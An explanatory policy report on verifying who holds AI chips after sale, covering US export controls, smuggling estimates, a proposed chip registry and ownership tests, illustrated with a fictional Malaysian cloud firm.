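# Verifying the buyers and ownership of AI compute after a sale

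## Why a check on the buyer goes out of date

AI chips are processors built for training and running AI models in data centres. They are usually compared with Nvidia's H100. Server makers mount several chips in each server, and a data centre links hundreds or thousands of servers so that they work as one machine. A firm can get this computing power, called AI compute, by buying the chips or by renting time on chips that somebody else owns and logging in from another country.

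The seller usually checks its customer once, before the deal. Chips run for years, and their holder can resell them, ship them abroad or rent them to new users long after that check. Verifying a buyer after the sale means finding out whether what the seller recorded is still true. The practice comes mostly from US export controls, which have restricted the supply of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Most of the evidence is from cases in which chips reached China despite the controls.

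### How chips reach a data centre

TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes and packages most of the chips that Nvidia designs (Tom's Hardware, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*). The chips then reach end customers by several routes, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) maps, drawing on Grunewald's earlier *How banned AI chips end up in China*. Some end customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and some through distributors and resellers. The few large distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to end customers. They supply resellers, which are small firms scattered around the world. The last firm in the chain is the operator, which runs the data centre where the chips are installed.

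Each sale in the supply chain has a different seller and buyer, so a chip designer may know its distributor well but not know who ends up with the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, and attributed the leak to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). This description suits Nvidia because it distances the company from blame, but it is still a fair account of how the chips travel. Avellar and Grunewald think it is infeasible to follow every chip's paper trail through so many intermediaries and jurisdictions.

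### What the controls cover

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods leave a country or later pass between foreign parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers them for AI chips. According to BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the chips are controlled because China's armed forces use them to speed up planning and decisions, to run autonomous systems and to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records, adds that states also impose controls because they want to stay ahead of their rivals in computing power. Avellar and Grunewald consider future international agreements on AI, whose parties would need some way to see who holds large amounts of computing power.

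The list of forbidden chips has changed several times. In late 2026, the H100 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell family may not go to China, but the H200 may go with a licence, because BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved such chips to case-by-case review in January. Besides shipments to China, the controls cover any company, wherever it operates, that has its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters in China, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Until recently, those companies could lawfully rent the chips in a third country, but a rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts large-scale renting.

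A seller therefore has to establish who its customer is through a know-your-customer (KYC) check. BIS advises sellers to ask for the customer's address, line of business, headquarters and ultimate parent. It also advises them to ask where the chips will run and whether the customer plans to use them, hold them in stock, resell them to a named party or rent them out. The 2025 guidance adds eleven warning signs. For example, a customer may have bought no advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022, give a virtual office as its address, refuse to disclose its parent company, or name a data centre that cannot show it has the power and cooling for the order.

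An order that is large relative to a country's data centre capacity can be a simple warning sign. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity in a country with a few hundred megawatts in all, and that comparison should have been enough to stop the order.

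A buyer's answers can be true when given and become false later, because ownership, location, intended use and end users can all change. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate know-your-customer (KYC) checks as useful for screening buyers before export but not for monitoring them afterward.

### What a seller has to know

US law gives the seller only a limited reason to check a buyer again. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert them, meaning to send them to a user or place that the rules do not allow. The regulations define knowledge to include having reason to know, including being aware that a violation is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a seller deliberately avoided the facts. If a transaction shows a warning sign, the seller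 must inquire. It may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to steer customers away from discussing end use.

All of this applies most strongly at the moment of sale. A year later, the seller has shipped the goods and been paid, and a new inquiry could only add to what it knows. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had never *knowingly* diverted its chips, which closely fits the standard.

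US export law still applies to controlled chips after they are sold abroad, so a foreign reseller that passes one to a forbidden user breaks that law. BIS can impose civil penalties on its own, but an arrest requires an indictment and an extradition, and access to the reseller's books requires help from its own government.

### Four parties behind the word "buyer"

An order form may list one name when four parties are involved. One company owns the chips. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns that company, perhaps through several intermediate firms. The operator runs the building and may have no stake in the servers inside it. The compute customer rents the capacity and may never go near the hardware. A large technology firm can fill all four roles itself, and a single form suits that arrangement best.

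The company that buys a server, the one that later owns it and the one that uses it can easily be different. Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites describe Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, renting banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from the subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. A check on the distributor would have shown that it was in an unusual business for a server owner, but would not have revealed Moonshot's involvement.

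A new name can also hide who owns a company. In March 2023 the United States put Inspur Group, a Chinese server maker, on the Entity List, a list of organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. The sign outside Inspur's Silicon Valley office soon changed to Aivres, the name of a new US subsidiary. Aivres then exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*, which draws on trade records. More than $3 billion of that was computers and equipment from Nvidia, including its Blackwell chips.

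### Four changes after the sale

Merbau Cloud is an invented firm owned by its two Malaysian founders. Early in 2025 it buys 1,000 H100s, in 125 eight-chip servers, from a reseller in Kuala Lumpur. It installs the servers in a hall leased from an operator in Johor and rents the capacity to a hospital group and a game studio. Sales to Malaysia needed no US licence at the time, so the reseller's check is the only one. Merbau answers every question truthfully and passes.

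First, Merbau moves 40 servers from the hall to a warehouse, and a freight forwarder ships them on to Hong Kong. Merbau still owns them, and its entry in the company register hasn't changed. But the servers' 320 chips, rated at 700 watts each, no longer draw power in Johor, which cuts the hall's power use by about 224 kilowatts.

Merbau then sells another 30 servers to a trading company, which leaves them where they are. A location check would find nothing wrong, but BIS defines an in-country transfer as a change of end user or end use, which can require a licence even if the servers don't move.

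In the third change, a Singapore holding company whose parent is headquartered in Shenzhen buys out Merbau's two founders. Merbau keeps its name, address and staff, but under the headquarters test it now counts as a Chinese company. A reseller that relied on last year's file would ship it more H100s in good faith.

Finally, the hospital group and the game studio leave, and an AI developer in Beijing rents the remaining 55 servers through a broker. An inspector could match every serial number in the hall and still miss the change in who uses the servers.

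| Change | Records that would show it | Who keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| The chips move | Bill of lading or air waybill, customs declaration, equipment and power logs, a location signal from the chip | Carrier, customs service, operator, chip designer |
| The chips are sold on | Invoice, or an entry in a chip registry if one existed | The two parties to the sale, the registry |
| The company changes hands | Share register, beneficial-ownership filing | Company registries in each country along the chain |
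| The capacity goes to a new customer | Rental contract, billing and account records | Merbau and the broker |

BIS does not appear in the right-hand column. The agency has licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these record cumulative shipments, not what a site holds today. Ordinary recordkeeping rules do not require a buyer to keep an inventory log. The party with the most to hide holds several of the records in the table, and the rest can be false. Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of illegally exporting 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, using shell companies and forged documents that gave Japan as the destination. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, 74 of the servers reached China.

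### What prompts a new check

An event can prompt a second look: a takeover, an unusually large order, a chip that stops answering. So can the calendar.

Checks triggered by an event focus effort where something has happened, but someone has to notice the event and ask the right question about it. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff, who came to check that the expensive equipment was properly installed. The research group Epoch AI still lists the order among its smuggling cases in *Diversion and resale* (2026).

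Checks at fixed intervals do not depend on anyone noticing a change, but they can find it late. If changes happen at random times, a check every six months finds them three months late on average, and a server can cross a border in days. US rules had one such scheme, in which pre-approved data centres kept inventory logs and reported to BIS twice a year. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records that the November 2026 rule abolished it.

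Avellar and Grunewald would combine cheap, frequent remote checks on location with an inspection whenever a check finds an anomaly. That is sensible for chips that move, but it would have missed the other three changes at Merbau because the hardware stayed in place.

Nvidia has recently begun rechecking its existing customers. Soha's *Chip AI vẫn tuồn vào Trung Quốc suốt nhiều năm*, a Vietnamese report that relays Financial Times reporting, describes staff visiting data centres, verifying contracts and interviewing end users. More than half of Nvidia's former Asian customers did not make the new approved list, though they can reapply. This figure is a poor guide to how quickly a check goes out of date, because some of these customers may have changed since their first check and others may never have faced a strict one.

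### How many chips have gone astray

Nobody has measured that decay directly, but researchers have estimated how many chips ended up in China against the rules. Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate, the best recent one, has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. H100-equivalents express chips of different speeds as the matching number of H100s. The median number of physical chips is about 466,000. The 660,000 H100-equivalents would be roughly a third of all the AI compute in China and 3% of the world's.

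Epoch AI reached the figure by combining two estimates, with more weight on the one from the export side. For that estimate, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and discounted them for allegations that may prove false or overstated. It then scaled the result up on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which gave a median of 530,000. For the estimate from the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), and allowed for chips that bypass the dealers. That gave 700,000.

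The weakest part of the estimate is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives its plausible range as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. About nine-tenths of the documented total also comes from just two cases, the Super Micro indictment and the reporting on a Singapore cloud firm named Megaspeed. No court has ruled on the indictment. Megaspeed denies smuggling, so the model lets its contribution fall as low as zero.

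Other estimates are similar, though not all are independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, but Epoch AI took part of its dealer model from that work. Customs data provide a separate test, though only for one route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets the gap as a sign of smuggling.

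The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware in China by November 2026. Tom's Hardware converts this into 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, depending on the chip model, which would exceed the top of Epoch AI's range. However, SemiAnalysis has published no chip count, and the number of chips is smaller if its gigawatts include power for the rest of each server. Epoch AI's range remains safer to use because others can inspect how it was calculated.

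These figures exclude chips that Chinese customers rented in lawful data centres abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

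## Recording who holds each chip

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely, partly because nobody has a list of where the chips ought to be. A chip registry is a database that would provide this list, recording every AI chip's serial number, holder, location and transfers since it left the factory. Inspectors would also need a registry because, as Avellar and Grunewald note, they can confirm that a data centre holds the right chips only if they have a record of which chips belong there. As of December 2026, no registry tracks AI chips across borders, though several governments keep, or plan to keep, records that would supply part of the data for one.

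### From the factory to the scrapyard

The chip designer starts the record by entering each chip's serial number and model after the chip passes its final test. Few companies would have to do this. Convergence Analysis, a research group that examined a possible US registry in 2024, estimated that Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. Most other designers kept their chips in-house and sold access to them over the internet.

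The first sale adds a new holder to the record. If that holder is a server builder, it has to link the chips' serial numbers to the server's serial number, so that later buyers and inspectors can identify the chips from the label on the outside of the server.

At each resale, the seller reports which serial numbers it shipped and to whom, and the buyer reports which ones arrived. The registry changes the holder only when the two reports match. If only the seller has reported a chip, it may still be in transit or may have gone somewhere else, while a chip reported only by the buyer came from an unknown source. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses two-sided reporting to track the more dangerous radioactive materials used in medicine and industry. Its National Source Tracking System requires the sender and the receiver to each report a transfer by the end of the next business day.

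When Merbau Cloud, the fictional Malaysian firm, sells 30 servers to a trading company, the registry should receive a report from each firm listing the same 240 chips. If neither firm reports the sale, the registry will still list Merbau as the holder. Requiring both parties to report exposes one that is careless or dishonest, but it does little if both have agreed to hide the sale.

The operator has to report a move even when the holder stays the same. Otherwise the records will still list the 40 servers that Merbau ships to Hong Kong as being in Johor. Repairs complicate this because a faulty chip may spend weeks at a depot, and a warranty replacement has a different serial number. When a chip is replaced, the operator has to report both the old chip's removal and the new one's arrival.

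A chip's record ends when its holder reports it scrapped. This is also the most convenient entry to falsify, since a chip that has supposedly been shredded can't be inspected. The remedy is again a second report, from the recycler or from the designer that took the chip back. Randomly asking holders to send in particular chips at short notice could test the entries for chips that are supposedly still in use.

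Finally, the holder counts what it has and compares the count with the registry. Holders of tracked radioactive sources do this every January.

### What a record contains

The table shows how a record for one of Merbau's chips might look in the summer of 2025. Total processing performance (TPP) is the US regulatory measure of a chip's speed, roughly its operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

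| Field | Entry | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip serial number, model and TPP | Serial number, H100, about 15,800 | Chip designer |
| Server serial number | Number on the server's outer label | Server builder |
| Holder and its ultimate parent | Merbau Cloud, no parent company | Buyer |
| Operator, site and rack | Operator of the Johor hall, rack 14 | Operator |
| Status | Installed (or stored, in transit, under repair, scrapped) | Holder |
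| Last transfer | 3 February 2025, from the Kuala Lumpur reseller | Seller and buyer |
| Export licence or exemption | None needed at the time | Seller |
| Last confirmation | Operator's count, 30 June 2025 | Whoever did the count |

The last field is easy to leave out, but without it a reader cannot tell an entry checked last month from one untouched for three years.

The registry also has to record a chip's site separately from the buyer's address. Singapore accounts for 22% of Nvidia's reported revenue, but only 1% of the chips are in use there, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said most chips sold to Singapore go straight to other destinations. A registry that relied on invoices would put about a fifth of Nvidia's sales in the wrong country.

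### Balancing the stock

A registry can compare the number of chips that a site should have with the number that somebody finds there. Suppose an operator has received 10,000 chips since it opened:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Received | 10,000 |
| Reported sold | −300 |
| Failed and scrapped | −45 |
| Expected on site | 9,655 |
| Counted on site | 9,400 |
| To explain | 255 |

The gap is 2.6% of the expected stock, and it does not prove diversion. Some of the chips may be at a repair depot, in a storeroom the inspector never saw, or at another site after a move for which someone forgot to file a notice. If all the chips sit in eight-chip servers, missing whole servers can explain at most 248 of the 255 missing chips, so at least seven need another explanation, such as single faulty modules or a miscount.

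Totals can also hide part of the problem. Suppose that 30 of the 9,400 chips on site have serial numbers that the registry lists as scrapped. Only 9,370 of the expected chips are present, so 285 are missing. The operator has either made 30 mistakes or reported working chips as dead so that it could sell them later. A registry without serial numbers would show a gap of 255 whether or not the 9,400 chips included any listed as scrapped.

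Each line of the balance is only as reliable as the party that reports it. An operator that wanted to close the gap could report 300 failures instead of 45, but this would raise its failure rate from 0.45% to 3%, and the chip designer could compare that rate with those of other customers. The operator could also invent a sale, but it would need a buyer willing to confirm receipt and to account for the chips at the buyer's next count.

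The registry also has to decide how large a gap it will tolerate. If it ignored anything below 1%, this operator could lose 96 chips, or 12 servers, at every annual count without anyone asking about them. The safer rule is to treat each missing serial number as unresolved until someone finds the chip.

### The records that US rules produce

US exporters already file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can read these filings, but the public cannot. Licence applications add the quantities and end users that the exporter declared. Together, the filings and applications could start many of the records in a registry, but they provide only the "received" line of the stock balance.

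Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips through the paperwork, from the manufacturer's contract to the bill of lading and the intake record at the data centre. Certifiers of sustainable commodities trace goods in a similar way. The researchers rate the method's effectiveness as low, because companies can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures. They see its most practical use as confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

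An older rule for high-performance computers goes slightly further. Under the rule, as published in the eCFR, the official online edition of US federal regulations, exporters must report certain shipments by the end of the month after they leave. The report includes the carrier and the end user's name, address and contact. BIS therefore has somebody to call, but exporters report only once per export, and nobody updates the entry afterwards.

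The United States came closest to recording current stock with the Data Center Validated End User programme. Approved data centres kept inventory logs and filed half-yearly reports, and in return could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Under the conditions as of August 2026, republished by the US trade regulation website CustomsMobile, one class of approved company could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside a list of favoured countries, and no more than 7% in any single country off the list. A company with 200,000 identical chips could therefore have 50,000 outside the listed countries, with at most 14,000 of those in any one country, such as Malaysia.

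Shipment records alone are not enough to apply such limits, because the company has to know how many working chips it owns in each country, including those of its parents and subsidiaries. The limits came from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS formally withdrew in November 2026. BIS never enforced the rule, so there is little evidence of how well companies would have counted their chips. The withdrawal also ended the data centre programme, although The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS kept the general Validated End User programme for other goods.

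### The five-country rule

The rule that ended the programme created new records by requiring exporters, since 19 November 2026, to have a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS explains in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. BIS reviews each application individually and considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS on enforcement.

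Recipients need no licence if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States. The exporter must instead report these sales to BIS by the first business day of the month after the transaction, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). According to the National Law Review, the report includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the export classification, the product name and stock code, the total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date.

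This duty is close to the seller's half of a transfer report. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also applies to firms that re-export chips or transfer them within a country. A Malaysian reseller that supplies the local branch of an American company would therefore have to report the sale to the US government.

The list has no serial numbers, however, and includes no matching report from the buyer. BIS could work out that a site in Johor had received 2,000 chips, but an inspector who found 2,000 there a year later could not tell from the reports whether they were the same chips. The reports also cover the customers that worry BIS least. For other customers, BIS has the licence file, which describes what the applicant intended to do.

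Merbau's 1,000 chips arrived in 2025, so neither kind of record covers them. The rule also applies to transfers *within* the five countries, so Merbau would now need a licence to sell 30 servers to the trading company next door. An honest application would give BIS its first record of those servers, but BIS would still have no record of them if Merbau kept them.

### Malaysia's plan to count imports

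Malaysia's government can visit the data centres, but it does not know who bought the chips. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, he has asked the United States for a list of the importing companies so that officials can create registry records and watch for chips that leave the country.

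On 12 November Johari announced that a Malaysian law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) they import. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) adds that companies planning new sites would have to name the operator and the location. Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 are running, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The disclosure will cover only chips subject to US export controls. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the government expects to introduce its data centre bill in Parliament in 2027.

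The gap in Malaysia's records already hampers its investigators. The country has controlled the export and transshipment of US-made AI chips since July 2025. When Johari announced the disclosure law, he said that some data centre tenants had imported GPUs and later re-exported them. Six days later he told reporters that he had not seen any documents to prove it. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* describes officials checking past customs declarations and shipping manifests to find out whether any GPUs had left, how many, and who sent them. A registry with notices of moves would let officials start from a list of chips that should be in the country, though it would not stop a determined smuggler.

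The plan may not produce such a list. An import figure gives only the stock on the day the chips arrive, and Johari has not said whether operators must report models and serial numbers or whether anyone will inspect the sites. Electricity use is too crude a substitute, because it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips in a building from its power consumption alone, according to Tom's Hardware, as cited by The Vanguard USA. A sudden fall in electricity use could still prompt an inspection.

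Where tenants bring their own servers, the tenants would have to do the reporting, and the site's operator would confirm what hardware arrived. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that operators of such sites may know little about who ultimately uses the machines, and that most have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients.

Singapore may be further along. Wong says his government tracks the advanced chips used in the country and knows "exactly how they are deployed" in its data centres. He has offered to help US officials check.

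### What happened to the US aircraft registry

The aircraft registry run by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows how inaccurate ownership records can become over decades. Aircraft have serial numbers, are expensive, change hands often and cross borders, and some owners hold them through trusts. The law required owners to tell the FAA when they sold or scrapped an aircraft or changed address, but many did not, and before 2010 registrations did not expire. That year the FAA estimated that about a third of its 357,000 aircraft records were inaccurate.

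It responded by cancelling every registration in stages over three years and making owners apply again. Registrations now expire unless the owner renews them, so an owner who ignores the registry no longer stays on it.

Renewal left some problems unsolved. In 2013 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA lacked required information for about 5,600 aircraft held in trust for foreign owners, more than half of all such aircraft. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2020 that the FAA generally accepted applicants' statements about themselves without verifying them.

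A chip registry should therefore have expiry dates from the start, but these would be weaker than the FAA's. An owner cannot lawfully fly an aircraft with a lapsed registration, and officials can see its number at the airports it has to use, whereas a chip with a lapsed registration can keep running in a closed building. The registry would need another penalty, such as having the designer refuse to repair the chip or sell its holder any more. Without one, I would expect the registry's records to go out of date at least as fast as the FAA's did.

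### Proposals for a national and a global registry

Convergence Analysis proposed that BIS run a US chip registry with two parts, registration at manufacture and reports of later transfers. It left out security features built into the chips, which it considered hard to implement and probably possible to bypass. The group saw domestic precedents for both parts because US arms-export rules already require American organisations to report transfers of defence goods.

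The group found no US precedent for requiring two foreign companies to report sales between them to the US government. It suggested covering these sales by expanding the foreign direct product rule, which the United States uses to control foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Companies that refused to report could lose access to American suppliers, including for future chips. The group expected allies to object to this as surveillance. The five-country rule has since imposed a narrower requirement, obliging some foreign resellers to report sales inside their own country, but only when the recipient is ultimately American.

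The president could order BIS to set up the registry, but Congress would generally have to provide any extra money. Convergence Analysis also expected smuggling to fall immediately. That seems too optimistic for the transfer reports, because the sales that matter most are the ones neither party wants to report. Registering chips at manufacture would help sooner, because investigators who found a chip in the wrong place could trace it to its first buyer and ask what happened to it next.

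*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an international system that could halt the training of AI models above a set amount of computing. The paper proposes tracing chips through a worldwide registry, custody records, checks on buyers and monitoring of key materials. The registry would help detect when one organisation controls too many chips, even if it bought them all lawfully, whereas export control agencies look for chips that have gone to the wrong place.

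They compare the arrangement to a tax system, in which employers withhold tax when they pay wages and auditors examine the accounts later. Reports at each sale would correspond to withholding, and supply chain audits would check those reports afterwards. Al Ramiah and colleagues draw on the treaties that govern nuclear and chemical weapons, but they do not assume that governments are ready to agree to anything similar for chips.

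### Chips that a registry would miss

A new registry would start without the chips already sold. Most lawful owners would probably register theirs later if repairs and resale depended on it, but smugglers would not. Epoch AI's median estimate is that banned chips in China already make up about 3% of the world's AI compute. If the world's total doubled each year and every new chip entered the registry, the same stock would make up less than 1% after two years, though it could still do as much computing as before.

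Countries that refuse to take part would leave a different gap, because the registry could show that a chip had entered such a country but not what happened to it afterwards. The United States can put pressure on countries that want its chips. Under the November rule, governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. These threats have less effect on China, where companies such as Huawei design AI chips that an American registry would never list. Those chips could be registered only under an agreement that China had joined.

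False registry entries can survive an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro. It alleges a scheme that used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already shipped to China. An inspector who compared the stickers with a registry would have found a match. A registry therefore needs a way to tie each entry to a working chip, either by testing the machine on site or by having the chip identify itself cryptographically.

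For a global agreement, the most important objection is that a developer could train a model on unregistered chips spread over many sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 operations as a possible first ceiling for a training run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, and might achieve 40% of that in practice. The run would then take roughly 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 3,200 H100s working for 90 days. That is ten sites with 320 chips each, the number that Merbau shipped to Hong Kong. Epoch AI's median estimate for banned chips in China is about 200 times the 3,200 needed for the run.

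Distance makes such a run harder because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, and links between cities are far slower than cables inside a building. Developers can reduce the traffic with methods such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo (2023), in which each site trains on its own for hundreds of steps before sharing its changes. If spreading the chips out still halved each chip's useful output, the developer would need 6,400 chips or six months. Either would be a real burden, but a well-funded developer could bear it. The computing required also falls over time as algorithms improve.

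A registry can't guarantee that nobody is secretly training a large model, but it can make secret training more expensive by keeping new chips out of the unregistered stock, so that the developer has to use older ones.

A developer could also spread its work over registered chips at several sites, each under a different company's name. Every entry would be true, but no single holder would look large. The November rule deals with a similar problem by adding up the computing power of data centres that share their work. It requires a licence when they give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s. Three linked sites with 320 H100s each would exceed this limit, although none would alone. A registry could add up its holders' chips in the same way, but only if it also recorded which holders had the same owner.

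## Tracking changes in who owns the buyer

A registry can group chips by owner only while its ownership records are current. A company's ownership can change, often through a transaction in another country, while its servers keep running in the same place.

### How a company comes under a new owner

The simplest way for a buyer's ownership to change is a sale of shares. When the founders of Merbau Cloud, the fictional Malaysian firm, sell all their shares to a Singapore holding company, they sign transfer forms and Merbau records the new shareholder in its books. Merbau's contracts, bank account and company number stay the same.

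A buyer may cease to exist when it merges with another company. If Merbau merged into a larger firm, a seller that searched for Merbau's old company number would find a dissolved company and might close its file on the buyer, even though the chips would now belong to a firm the seller had never checked.

An investor can also take a stake without buying anyone's shares. If the founders hold all 100 of Merbau's shares and the company issues 100 new ones to an investor, the investor owns half the company, even though the founders have kept all their shares.

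An investor can gain control of a company with a minority stake. One with 30% may negotiate the right to appoint most of the directors or veto the budget, and these terms are usually in a private shareholders' agreement.

Ownership can also change through lenders, because data centre firms borrow against their chips. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, raised $2.3 billion in 2023 with Nvidia chips as collateral. If a borrower defaults, a lender with a claim on the chips can take or sell them, and a lender with a claim on the shares can take over the company. Either can happen within weeks, and a seller that vetted the borrower probably did not check the lender.

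Finally, a buyer can acquire a barred owner without any transaction at all, when the United States blacklists a shareholder it already has.

### Which owners matter

US chip controls rely mainly on the headquarters test, which covers China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The test dates from November 2023, according to guidance BIS issued on 31 May (BIS, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed the test, so when BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, companies did not know whether the test had lapsed too. BIS confirmed a year later that it still applied.

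The headquarters test works well for a simple takeover by a Chinese company, but less well when several investors own a firm and none is clearly its parent, or when a parent moves its head office to Singapore and keeps the same owners.

Under the Affiliates Rule, which BIS has suspended for now, a foreign company falls under the same restrictions as its owners if listed parties together own 50% or more of it. "Listed" means named on the Entity List, on a similar list of military end users, or on certain parts of the Treasury's sanctions list. Before the rule, BIS applied a listed company's restrictions to its branches but not to its separately incorporated subsidiaries. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) notes an exception for subsidiaries that acted as an agent, front or shell for the listed company.

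Control tests are broader. US arms-export rules define foreign control as the ability to direct a firm's general policies or daily operations. Officials presume control once foreign persons hold 25% of the voting shares, unless one American holds at least as much, according to CustomsMobile's *Foreign ownership and foreign control*. Under the US rules for reviewing foreign investment, a "dominant minority" of the votes can also give control, according to eCFR's *Control*.

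The table applies the three tests to Merbau. The last column adapts the arms-export definition by replacing "foreign persons" with owners that are listed or headquartered in China.

| What happens to Merbau | Headquarters test | 50% test | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unlisted Shenzhen company buys all of it through Singapore | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Two listed Chinese companies buy 25% each, and each founder keeps 25% | Probably missed, since no company is the parent | Caught | Caught by the presumption |
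| A listed Chinese company buys 30% and appoints most of the directors | Unclear | Missed, though it is a warning sign | Caught |
| A listed Swiss company buys 60% | Missed | Caught | Caught |

The control test catches the most cases but is the hardest for outsiders to apply, because filings list ownership percentages but often omit board rights. BIS based the Affiliates Rule on ownership partly because exporters already apply the Treasury's 50% rule to sanctioned parties. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) treats a large minority stake or a shared board member as a warning sign that calls for further inquiry, not as an automatic bar.

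### Counting shares through a chain

Suppose two listed companies, Alder and Birch, each buy 25% of Merbau. Their stakes add up to 50%, so the 50% test covers Merbau, even if Alder and Birch are competitors who never speak to each other. BIS gives an example with stakes of 35% and 15% that has the same result. If the two owners face different restrictions, the stricter set applies to the whole company, even if the more restricted owner has the smaller stake.

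Chains are less intuitive. Suppose instead that Alder owns 60% of a holding company, Cedar, and Cedar owns 50% of Merbau. The obvious calculation multiplies the shares:

0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

By that measure, Alder owns 30% of Merbau, well under half. BIS and the Treasury instead start at the top of the ownership chain and check at each step whether barred owners hold at least half. Alder owns 60% of Cedar, so Cedar counts as barred. Cedar's entire 50% stake in Merbau then counts, which is enough for Merbau to be covered.

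Multiplying the percentages gives Alder's share of Merbau's profits, assuming that profits follow shares. Following the chain comes closer to measuring votes, because whoever holds 60% of Cedar can normally decide how Cedar votes all of its Merbau shares. Miller & Chevalier's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule* reproduces Treasury guidance in which a sanctioned person owns 50% of one company, which owns 50% of another. The second company is blocked, although the person's economic share of it is only 25%. If it owned 50% of a third company, that company would be blocked too, although the person's share would be only 12.5%.

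Multiplying does not always give the more lenient result, as the last row of this table shows.

| Alder's holdings | Following the chain | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of Cedar, which owns 50% of Merbau | 50%, covered | 30%, not covered |
| 60% of Cedar, which owns 49% of Merbau | 49%, not covered | 29.4%, not covered |
| 49% of Cedar, which owns 60% of Merbau, plus 30% of Merbau held directly | 30%, not covered | 59.4%, covered |

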